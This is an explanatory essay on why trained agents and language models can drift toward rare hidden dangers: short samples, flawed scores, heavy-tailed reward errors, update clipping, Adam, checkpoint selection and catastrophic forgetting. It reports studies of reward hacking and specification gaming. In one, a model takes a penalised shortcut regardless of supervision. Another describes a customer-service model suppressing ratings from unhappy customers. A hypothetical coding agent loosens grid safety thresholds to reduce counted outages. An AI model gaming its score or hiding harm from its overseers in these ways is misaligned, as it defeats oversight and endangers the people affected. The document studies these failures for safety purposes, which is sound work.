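After 100 trials, about 90% of the learners are still exposed, and the rule has prevented only about five disasters. After 10,000 trials, nearly all are safe, and the rule has prevented about 9,000 disasters. Although the learners and their rule are the same throughout, an observer who stopped at 100 trials would conclude that experience makes learners reckless, while one who arrived at 10,000 would think it makes them cautious.

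Before acquiring this caution, on average, a learner uses the risky policy for 1,000 trials, collects about 200 in premiums, and then loses 500 in the first disaster, for a net loss of about 300.

In this example the learners are right to switch, although a single disaster is weak evidence for switching. If the loss were 100 instead of 500, the risky policy would be worth 1.1 on average, making it the better choice, but the learners would abandon it at the same rate. By 3,000 trials, 95% of them would have given it up for good, and in every later trial they would earn 0.1 less on average than if they had kept it.

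A learner that keeps averages and sometimes experiments can recover from this mistake, but slowly. Suppose it suffers the loss of 100 on its 200th trial of the risky policy. Its average for that policy falls to 0.7, below the safe policy's 1.0, and it needs 300 more trials of the risky policy without a disaster to bring the average back to 1.0. If it now tries the risky policy only 1% of the time, this takes about 30,000 trials across both policies, and there is a 26% chance of another disaster during the 300 risky ones.

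### Rats that had met the danger before

An experiment with 20 rats shows how animals respond to a rare danger that they have already survived. Researchers gave each rat a choice of four ports. When the rat poked its nose into one, it received either sugar pellets or a time-out, during which it could earn nothing. At two of the ports, time-outs usually lasted 3 or 9 seconds, sometimes 36, and very rarely 240. At the other two, they usually lasted 6 or 12 seconds and never more than 15.

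Excluding the 240-second punishments, time-outs averaged 8.7 seconds at the exposed ports and 9.3 seconds at the protected ones, which gave the exposed ports a small advantage. One port of each kind also had a rare jackpot of 80 pellets. The rats completed 41 sessions of about 120 choices each, and extreme events occurred in fewer than one in 200 choices.

Thirteen of the rats avoided the exposed ports almost completely, and about half of these chose a protected port more than 90% of the time. Five others split their choices more evenly. After a 240-second time-out, the rats chose protected ports slightly more often over their next ten choices, while jackpots had no clear effect. A standard learning model, which averages rare and ordinary results together, described most of the rats poorly. A model that gave rare extreme events a separate weight fitted better for 17 of the 20.

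However, every rat had already experienced the extreme events at least four times during training, and in some sessions only the exposed ports were open. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a rat would behave if it had never had a 240-second time-out.

The choice of ports may also have exaggerated the avoidance. Before the test, the researchers assigned the protected options to the two ports that each rat already preferred, so some of the apparent avoidance could be habit. Habit is unlikely to explain all of it, because the typical rat changed about 29% of its choices between training and the final sessions. Assigning the ports at random would have made the experiment cleaner.

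### What this predicts for trained agents

If this account is right, a trained agent should become cautious about a danger when the disaster occurs during training, the learning process continues afterward, and the agent retains what it learned. A simulated car can crash without ending its training, so the crash can still change how it drives later. If the disaster destroys the learner, the remaining learners are those that never experienced it, so they have learned nothing about the risk.

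The number of trials matters too. A policy with a 1/1,000 disaster rate should have about 1,000 disasters in a million training episodes, enough for almost any learner to notice. If the rate is one in 10 million, the same training run has about a 90% chance of containing none. Long training can therefore produce an agent that is careful about common dangers but still exposed to rarer ones.

Caution can also fade. The language models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment returned to the gamble within two rounds of a large loss, even though they had access to the full history. Neural networks can forget what they learned about a danger once they stop encountering it, and people in organizations may treat a near miss as a success.

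Selecting learners by average score can undo the caution, even when every learner remembers perfectly. Suppose a developer trains the 1,000 learners from the table for 1,000 trials and keeps the one with the highest average score. The 368 learners that have never had a disaster all score 1.2. The other 632 score between 0.5 and 0.7 because each has lost 500 in a disaster. The developer therefore keeps a learner that still uses the risky policy, which averages 0.7 per trial in the long run, and discards every learner that has switched to the safe policy and now earns 1.0.

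## The case that the wrong score is to blame, not the short sample

Many flawed scores leave out harm that happens during testing, sometimes in every episode, whereas the arguments so far assume that a disaster lowers the score whenever it occurs. In other cases, the tests never include the conditions that make a policy dangerous. On a third view, these two problems cause most of the failures that people blame on short samples, and running more episodes would not help.

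### Three causes and a test to separate them

A policy can score well in testing and still do great harm in use for any of these reasons:

- Too few episodes: the loss can happen under the test conditions and would lower the score, but it hasn't happened yet. More of the same episodes would reveal it.
- Wrong conditions: the loss can't happen in the kind of episode that the tester runs. Only different episodes would reveal it.
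- Wrong score: the harm happens in the scored episodes, but the score doesn't count it.

To tell a wrong score from a short sample, the tester keeps the policy fixed and has an observer check the scored episodes for harm without relying on the score. If the observer finds harm that the score left out, the score is wrong. If the episodes contain no such harm, the tester runs many more under the same conditions. If a loss then appears and lowers the score, the original test was too short. If the loss appears only when the conditions change, the original test used the wrong conditions.

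A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital might take a blind corner at full speed, which earns it 1.2 points per run instead of the 1.0 it would earn by slowing down. Hitting someone ought to lose it 500 points.

| Cause | What happens at the corner | Score after 100 runs | Score after a million similar runs | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few episodes | The robot hits someone in 1 of 1,000 runs | Usually 1.2 | About 0.7 | More runs |
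| Wrong conditions | All tests take place at night, when the corridor is empty | 1.2 | 1.2 | Daytime runs |
| Wrong score | The robot hits someone in 1 of 20 runs, but only deliveries count | 1.2 | 1.2 | Watching the runs |

If the cause is a test that is too short, more runs eventually reverse the preference for the fast robot. Under the other two causes, the fast robot outscores the slow one in every test, however long, so the search moves toward more dangerous policies even with unlimited data.

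### Training agents on flawed scores

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported an early systematic experiment on wrong scores. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In four simulated settings, agents steered self-driving cars among human drivers, set COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers defined a true reward for each setting, then trained agents on a proxy, a different reward meant to stand in for it. Some of the nine proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a goal in the wrong way or left it out, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge.

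The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. They also tried longer training in Riverraid, finer control of the cars' acceleration, and more COVID testing, which gave the agent better information. Larger networks ended up with a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

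The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was mainly to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 90 cars on the highway and 10 on the ramp. If everyone merges and drives at 50 miles per hour, the average is 50. If the 10 stay on the ramp and the other 90 drive at 60, the average rises to 54, even though the 10 never finish their commutes.

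By the three-cause test, the problem here is a wrong score. Anyone watching a single episode could see the stranded cars, and more episodes would only measure the average speed more precisely. Warning signs were harder to find in advance. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, and the trend among smaller networks did not predict the sudden drops. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

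Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested three of these settings again and added two others. In all five, agents trained only on the proxy earned far less true reward than a reasonable starting policy. In traffic, they scored −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a standard model of human driving. Agents trained on the true reward in the same simulator reached −930. Since agents could learn to drive well when given the right score, a lack of experience probably doesn't explain the failure.

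Which score is "wrong" depends on what the designer wants. In the insulin experiment, Pan and colleagues used medical risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true reward, to reflect the priorities of someone who struggles to pay for insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true goal and used a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

A flawed score does damage when its errors are larger for the behavior that the search favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them all correctly. When the errors are uneven, the true reward often rises and then falls as training continues, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). That paper derives a rule for stopping before the decline, though stopping early can also give up real improvement.

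### Language models and the same distinction

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small grid puzzles that separate a wrong score from difficult conditions. In some, the visible score leaves out something the designers care about, and a hidden score includes it. In others, the score is complete, but the agent must handle hazards or changed surroundings.

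In one puzzle, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.1 on the visible score but 13.4 on the hidden one. The models did well on most of the puzzles with complete scores. The exception was a puzzle about changed surroundings, where GPT-5-mini averaged −34 out of a maximum of about 40. But the researchers had not trained the models on an original layout, so this is a weak test of what happens when conditions change.

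The models also were not told their goal, so some of the poor results may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing puzzle, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, though a model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible score, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened.

The evidence on capability is mixed, so the link Pan and colleagues found between capability and harm does not always hold. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained versions exploited flawed instructions or scores 32% to 170% more often. But among coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps between visible and hidden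 tests for stronger models, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable models cheated less among Anthropic's reasoning models.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

Developers often train language models on a score that itself comes from a neural network, called a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgments. Because the reward model is most reliable on familiar text, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximizes:

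average score − β × D(new policy ‖ starting policy)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of output x under the new policy and the starting policy. The divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs, so it is zero if the two policies give every output the same probability and large if the new policy often produces text that used to be very unlikely.

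Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. They split the score into true usefulness plus an error. Under the starting policy, the error may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence close to zero, yet are no more useful than the starting policy. The proof also assumes that the score depends only on the finished text and that each choice of word has a predictable effect on the text. Both assumptions fit ordinary language-model training.

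If a new policy produces errors above a large number t in a fraction 1/t of its outputs, those errors add roughly 1 or more to the average score, because 1/t × t = 1. The table shows the divergence when such errors originally had a probability of 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Size of error, t | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
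| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same boost for almost no penalty by making its errors rarer and more extreme, whereas with a light tail the penalty stays near 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the policy more and more useful. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and without it the result can fail even when errors are light-tailed.

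The theorem establishes only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one model overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a plausible danger for future scores, but there is little evidence that it affected these two models.

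Other penalties may work better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence keeps the score from inflating without limit for some kinds of heavy tail. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more severely. In the heavy-tailed example above, it would be about 100 when t is 100 and would keep growing with t. It would also fail, however, if the tail were heavy enough to have infinite variance. Their version compares the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they choose. With the best penalty strength, it improved the true reward in traffic to −1,150, about twice as good as the human-driving model.

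A rare loss missing from the sample and a heavy-tailed error are easy to confuse because both involve rare, extreme events, but they inflate the score in different ways. In the first case, the score is too high because a real loss hasn't occurred yet. In the second, a mistakenly high score raises the average when it occurs. More episodes help with a missing loss but not with a heavy-tailed error, since the theorem already uses exact averages. If someone keeps the best of many outputs, a larger sample can even make things worse because an enormous error has more chances to occur.

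Capping the score removes heavy-tailed errors, but it can also hide real disasters. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to take huge losses into account. Suppose a developer limits every reward in the original two-policy example to between −2 and 2. The risky policy's loss of 500 now counts as a loss of 2, so its average becomes about 1.197, which is higher than the safe policy's 1.0. A longer test would not correct this ranking, because the capped score leaves out most of the loss.

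### How the causes combine

Someone who blames short samples can reply that people often keep using a wrong score only because nobody has seen the harm it omits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine typical behavior and choose a score that fits it. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow among human drivers, who almost never stop permanently on a ramp. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are otherwise pessimistic about flawed scores, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* they say that designers can typically patch a score once they have identified a failure. However, there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

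Suppose the hospital robot's score counts only deliveries, and the robot hits someone once in 1,000 runs. A designer who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no collisions, and would then see no reason to add a penalty for them. Scoring a million more runs automatically wouldn't help, because the score ignores collisions, but having someone watch a few thousand probably would.

This reply works less well for the highway ramp. A much longer record of human driving would probably not have exposed the flaw, but watching one episode of the trained policy would have. A policy can also influence which results reach its designers. One of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests measures whether a customer-service model withholds its rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones. If it does, collecting more ratings won't correct the average, because unhappy customers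 will still be underrepresented.

The reply is strongest when the trained policy's harm is rare. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This makes outages less frequent but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

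Marklund and colleagues offer this as an example of a flawed objective, but a short record would also hide the danger. A blackout during the test would lower the score, but it would count as only one outage. If the looser thresholds prevented 50 small shutdowns a year and caused one regional blackout per decade, the agent's record would show 499 fewer outages over ten years. To see the problem in the score, the power company would need both a record long enough to include a blackout and a score that accounted for its size.

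## Does gradient training drift the way selection does?

Selection only ranks candidates, so it treats losing by 500 points the same as losing by one. Gradient training also uses the size of each loss, which raises a reasonable objection to the drift argument. The standard update in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches of episodes points toward a higher true average reward, with disasters counted in full. So training should move away from the risky policy even if few batches contain a disaster.

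The objection is right about the average, but a developer usually trains a policy only once or a few times, and often modifies the training in ways that shrink extreme results.

### The average update and the typical update

Suppose a learner faces the choice from the two-policy example and has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability p of choosing the risky policy in each episode. θ is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so p is 50% when θ is 0 and rises with θ. The expected reward is the sum of each choice's probability times its average reward. The derivative of a probability P equals P times the derivative of ln P, so differentiating the expected reward gives:

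gradient = average of [reward × derivative of ln P(choice)]

This is an average over the learner's own episodes, so a batch of them gives an estimate even when the disaster rate is unknown. Developers usually subtract a typical reward from each result first. Using this difference, called the advantage, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

The derivative of ln P is 1−p for the risky choice and −p for the safe one. If p is 50% and a batch contains 32 risky and 32 safe episodes, the gradient estimate simplifies to 0.25 × (average risky reward − average safe reward). Without a disaster, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.2, or +0.05, which pushes training toward the risky policy. One disaster lowers the average risky reward to −14.4 and the estimate to −3.86. That push is about 77 times as large and in the opposite direction.

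The chance that 32 risky episodes contain no disaster is 0.999³², so about 97% of updates push toward the risky policy. The other 3% are large enough to make the average equal the true gradient, 0.25 × (0.7 − 1.0) = −0.075. The scores were also right on average, though most individual scores were too favorable.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the policy changes. If each update adds the full estimate to θ, about 18 updates without a disaster raise the share of risky choices from 50% to 70%, and about half of all runs get that far without one. If the next batch contains a disaster, the share falls to about 19%. The learner then tries the risky policy less often, so the share recovers slowly, and over a long run the policy moves in the average direction of the updates. A developer who stops after 18 updates therefore has about an even chance of keeping a policy that has become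 more dangerous and had no disasters in training.

Smaller steps help a lot. If each update adds only a tenth of the estimate, reaching 70% without a disaster takes about 180 updates, and the chance of that many clean updates in a row is about 0.1%. The run would include several disasters before the policy moved far. If disasters were a hundred times rarer, though, even this slower run would usually have none.

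*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the problem as one of variance, because crashes carry most of the useful information for training a self-driving car but are so rare that the estimated gradient is very noisy and can mislead the learner. It proposes training only on episodes with critical events, assuming that ordinary episodes contribute nothing on average. That assumption fails when risk earns a premium, because ordinary episodes then push the policy steadily toward risk. Dropping them would remove that push but also discard a real benefit that the learner should weigh against the danger.

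### Devices that remove the rare correction

A loss of 500 makes training unstable, so developers have good reasons to limit its effect. But in the two-policy example, only the rare large update keeps the average update in favor of the safe policy. The table shows how several common methods of limiting large updates change the update from the batch of 32 risky and 32 safe episodes. Positive numbers are pushes toward the risky policy.

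| Device | Update with no disaster | Update with one disaster | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | −3.86 | −0.075 |
| Limit the size of the update to 1 | +0.05 | −1.00 | +0.017 |
| Count no outcome as worse than −10 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.047 |
| Divide advantages by the spread of scores | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.48 |
| Pass/fail, with a pass above 0 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.00025 |
| Pass/fail, with a pass above 1.1 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.25 |

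The floor of −10 works like the cap on rewards in the previous section. It raises the risky policy's expected score to about 1.19, above the safe policy's 1.0, so even the exact gradient now favors the risky policy. Any floor above about −199 has this effect.

Dividing by the spread of scores is common in training language models. In a clean batch, the scores differ by only 0.2, so the division magnifies a small premium. A disaster makes the spread very large, so the division shrinks every score in that batch, including the disaster's. The clean update is about eight times as large as the corrective one, and a loss of 5,000 instead of 500 would barely change that ratio.

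Pass/fail rewards discard the size of both the loss and the premium, so which policy training favors depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. If both policies pass in ordinary episodes, training has no push toward risk, and the rare failures push it weakly toward the safe policy. If only the risky policy earns enough to pass, training favors it even on a batch that includes a disaster.

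Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training method, limits updates in a more complicated way. It takes several small steps on each batch and tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an episode stops contributing to the update once this ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction the episode favors. With a limit of 20%, and if the individual steps are small, a disaster can lower the probability of the risky choice from 50% to about 40% before that episode stops contributing. Eight clean updates of +0.05 would undo the resulting change of about −0.4 in θ. Disasters occur only about once in 32 updates, so the policy would drift toward risk.

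Garg, Zhanson and colleagues studied extreme updates in PPO on eight simulated robot tasks in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021). Most of these updates came from large negative advantages, meaning results far worse than predicted, and they became more extreme as training continued. PPO's usual limits did not remove them. When the researchers also cut off large negative advantages, using a threshold tuned for each task, measured performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

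Those outliers probably included a lot of error, because the learner's predictions were too high for those actions. The researchers did not look at rare disasters, but a developer who tuned the cutoff on clean scores would see a similar improvement in a task with hidden losses. Garg and colleagues also tried splitting each batch into blocks and using a kind of median of the blocks' gradients, which came close to standard PPO on seven tasks. In the two-policy example, a single disaster would affect only one of eight blocks, and the median would stay at +0.05.

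### Optimizers that rescale the gradient

The widely used optimizer Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A rare gradient much larger than the rest enlarges its own divisor, which reduces its effect. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) constructs a problem in which the gradient is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise. The gradients in a full cycle sum to +1, so the learner should move toward one end of the range, but Adam ends up at the other. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Adam also failed on a random version in which a large term appears once in 500 steps, while a variant that delays the divisor by one step converged.

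Larger batches do not reliably solve this. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) gives examples in which Adam fails at any batch size smaller than the full dataset. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) finds that Adam can fail at every setting of its two memory parameters, even when gradient sizes differ by no more than a factor of three.

These are constructed problems, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) argues that the ordinary algorithm can converge. But it also restates an earlier result that, for any fixed settings in a range that includes the usual defaults, Adam ends up at the wrong solution if the cycle is long enough. With a typical setting, Adam's divisor reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates. The two-policy example has a disaster about every 32 updates, so the divisor stays fairly steady and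 Adam still moves in the average direction. If disasters were tens of thousands of updates apart, the last one would have almost no effect on the divisor by the time the next arrived. Leaving aside momentum, the next disaster could then produce a step at most about 32 times as large as an ordinary one, however great the loss.

### A simulated robot that learned to run too fast

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested gradient training on tasks with rare disasters. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned rewards for moving, but speeds above 2 carried a 5% chance of damage, which ended the episode with a large penalty. They compared ordinary training with a method that chose how often damage occurred during training, and ran each from ten random starts.

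Under ordinary training, the true expected reward fell sharply after about 750 updates, as the robot began to exceed the speed limit. The median run ended at −1,669, and the middle half of runs ended between −1,747 and −1,585. The method that controlled the damage rate raised it to about 50% for most of training and ended at 674. Fixed damage rates of 30% to 70% eventually worked about as well.

This is good evidence that gradient training can drift. Exposure rose during training in most of the runs, even though a 5% risk is not very rare. More frequent damage prevented the rise, so the robot was able to learn the safer speed. The training algorithm may have contributed, because it limited how far the policy could change in one update, so a batch with damage could move the policy little further than a batch without it. The published curves show the true expected reward rather than the score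 used in training, so they don't show whether that score was still rising as the robot sped up.

Training made the opposite mistake when the rare events were gains. Another simulated robot usually had a target speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes the target was 4, with a large bonus. With ordinary training, the robot settled at a speed of 2 and ended with a median reward of 1,071, compared with 5,464 when the researchers controlled how often the bonus episodes appeared.

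### Rare successes in a puzzle world

Gradient training may also fail to learn a useful action because the policy seldom tries it. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied agents that had to find a cooperative partner among many uninterested ones. Gradient methods struggled when the rewarding encounters were rare. An evolution strategy, which scores whole policies and builds new ones from the best, was unaffected by their rarity.

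In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes gradient training needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, so switching tools is the better choice.

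The researchers controlled how often the original games showed this switch, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. Each model made several attempts at a problem, and each attempt's advantage was its pass/fail reward minus the average reward across those attempts. When all the attempts succeeded or all failed, every advantage was zero, so the model learned nothing from them.

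Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most 1 of 232. Training instead cut the switch's probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked in most games and kept earning rewards.

Before training, the researchers could predict a run's chances from the number of groups expected to contain a successful switch. If q is the probability that one attempt switches and wins, and each group has N attempts, then:

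expected successful groups = number of groups × [1 − (1−q)^N]

Runs with about 35 successful groups had even odds of learning, those with 10 had about a 10% chance, and those with 80 had about a 90% chance. If q is 1 in 10,000, a run with 6,400 groups of 16 attempts would have about 10 successful groups on average, so it would probably fail to learn.

More training restored learning at the 1-in-232 level, where 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the original budget learned the switch, almost exactly as predicted. Most runs learned it for all nine tested rules or for none, so a developer who tried only one run near the threshold could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Dividing advantages by their spread raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. Limiting the size of updates made no detectable difference; with pass/fail rewards, there was no enormous loss to suppress.

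Rare dangers may work in a similar way, though this is an inference rather than a finding of the study. The closest parallel is a precaution that helps only occasionally, such as checking for people before taking a blind corner. If the policy rarely takes the precaution and usually succeeds without it, training could make the precaution rarer still. But the figure of 35 shouldn't apply to disasters. Rewarding an action makes it more common and so produces more successes to learn from, whereas punishing it leaves fewer examples. The penalty for a disaster can also be so large that a single occurrence is enough to change the policy, provided the penalty hasn't been reduced.

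### Choosing checkpoints and accepting changes

Developers usually add selection to gradient training by saving copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and keeping the one that scores highest. In the earlier run, the checkpoint just before the first disaster chose the risky policy 70% of the time. On a test with no disasters, it scores about 1.14 and the checkpoint just after the disaster scores 1.04, but their true values are 0.79 and 0.94. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring checkpoint therefore undoes the correction that the gradient made after the disaster.

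Self-improvement loops for language models repeat this kind of choice many times. The model proposes changes to its own instructions or code, tests them on a small set of tasks, and keeps a change that scores better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, define the measured gain as the new version's result minus the current version's, averaged over n test items. In each round, they choose the best of K proposals.

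They then calculate how much the chosen proposal's gain is overstated, an instance of the optimizer's curse. Let s be the spread of the proposals' true effects, e the spread of the measurement errors specific to each proposal, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four proposals). With fresh test items:

average overstatement = κe² / √(s² + e²)

If true effects vary by 3 percentage points and errors by 6, the best of four proposals looks about 5.5 points better than it is. The formula applies before the loop decides whether to accept that proposal. When most proposals are harmful, measurement overstates the accepted ones by more. If a loop makes one proposal per round, each 6 points worse than the current version, and the measurement error is also 6 points, it will accept 16% of them. After 20 rounds, true accuracy will have fallen by about 19 points on average,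 although every accepted change looked like an improvement.

Hu and Tang tested loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving math problems. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. When loops reused the same 16 test items, their final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On banking requests, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

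Stricter acceptance rules did not help over complete runs.

| Rule | When it accepts the best proposal | True accuracy compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Its measured gain is above zero | n/a |
| McNemar test | The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level | 7 and 12 points lower for two models on question classification |
| Select, then confirm | It wins on half of the items and again on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
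| Bayesian gate | Its estimated true gain, given results from a pilot run, is also positive | 2.1 points lower on average |

The last two differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The simple rule may have done so well partly because a version with a lucky score on reused items is hard to beat, which already makes the loop more conservative.

Strictly speaking, these loops do not show drift toward hidden risk. Hu and Tang's model assumes that measurement errors are unrelated to true effects, so the chosen proposal's effect is overstated, but the proposal is still no worse, on average, than the others. Hidden tail exposure breaks that assumption, as in the twenty-policy example, and none of the rules in the table can correct for it. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final versions on 64 items that the loop never used. This removed the average bias in reported gains,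 but 64 items would still miss a 1-in-1,000 failure about 94% of the time.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some developers train a model to do well when only the best of several attempts counts. For pass/fail tasks, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1−q)^k, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@16 of 56%. For other rewards, the measure is the expected reward of the best attempt.

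The worst attempts don't affect either measure. In the two-policy example, the best of two risky episodes is 1.2 unless both are disasters, which happens once in a million pairs. The risky policy's expected best is therefore about 1.1995, compared with 1.0 for the safe policy. More training data would not change that ranking.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method that combines these objectives for all values of k. It takes the logarithm of the policy's chance of exceeding each possible reward threshold and averages the results. A threshold that the policy exceeds once in 100 attempts gets 100 times as much weight in the gradient as one it always exceeds.

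With the two-policy rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, this objective is highest when the learner picks the risky policy about 40% of the time, which is the premium of 0.2 divided by the expected disaster loss of 0.5. Ordinary training would reach its highest expected reward by never picking the risky policy.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues used TailRL to train a small language model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was the speedup for a correct program and zero for an incorrect one. Models trained with two standard methods learned to copy the original program, so more than 98% of their answers were correct but no faster. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs, but its average reward was 2.92, compared with just under 1 for the others. The best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

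In that task, a test suite could discard an incorrect program before anyone used it, so a failed attempt did little harm. The same objective would be poorly suited to an agent whose attempts all take effect. Eight episodes of the risky policy have a 0.8% chance of including at least one loss of 500, but an objective that counts only the best episode would almost never reflect that loss.

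## Do learners remember dangers they have stopped meeting?

A single disaster can push gradient training back toward a safe policy, but the correction may not last. Once the policy avoids the danger, its new episodes no longer include it, and a neural network can forget what it learned from the old ones. This is an instance of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

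### Why avoiding a danger can bring it back

A learner that stores its estimates in a lookup table keeps a separate entry for every situation. If the entry for stepping off a cliff is −500, it stays at −500 until the learner steps off again, however long it trains elsewhere. This is partly why the hot stove effect can last a long time.

A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so an update for one situation also shifts the estimates for others. While the agent still occasionally falls off the cliff, each fall corrects the estimate near the edge. Once it stops falling, it no longer gets those corrections, and updates from safer positions can gradually raise the estimate until the agent returns to the edge.

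Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training draws random batches. If the buffer holds only the latest million steps, a disaster drops out a million steps after it happens. If the buffer keeps every step, disasters stay in it but are drawn less often as safe steps accumulate. For example, if an agent has 1,000 disasters and then goes 100 million steps without one, disasters make up about one in 100,000 stored steps, and a batch of 32 contains one about once in 3,100 updates.

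### Recurring deaths in two simple games

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the problem in a game simple enough to solve by hand. They tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action.

In their game, Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position runs from 0 to 1 and starts at random between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, and the game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn equals the player's position, so it is larger higher up the hill. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode.

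The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which takes the player over the edge in roughly 25 to 75 turns. The player kept dying periodically for as long as the network kept learning. The game rewards risk, since standing at 0.95 earns 0.05 more per turn than standing at 0.90 but leaves less room for error. Once the network's estimate of how bad a fall is has weakened, the reward for height leads the player back to the edge.

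Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

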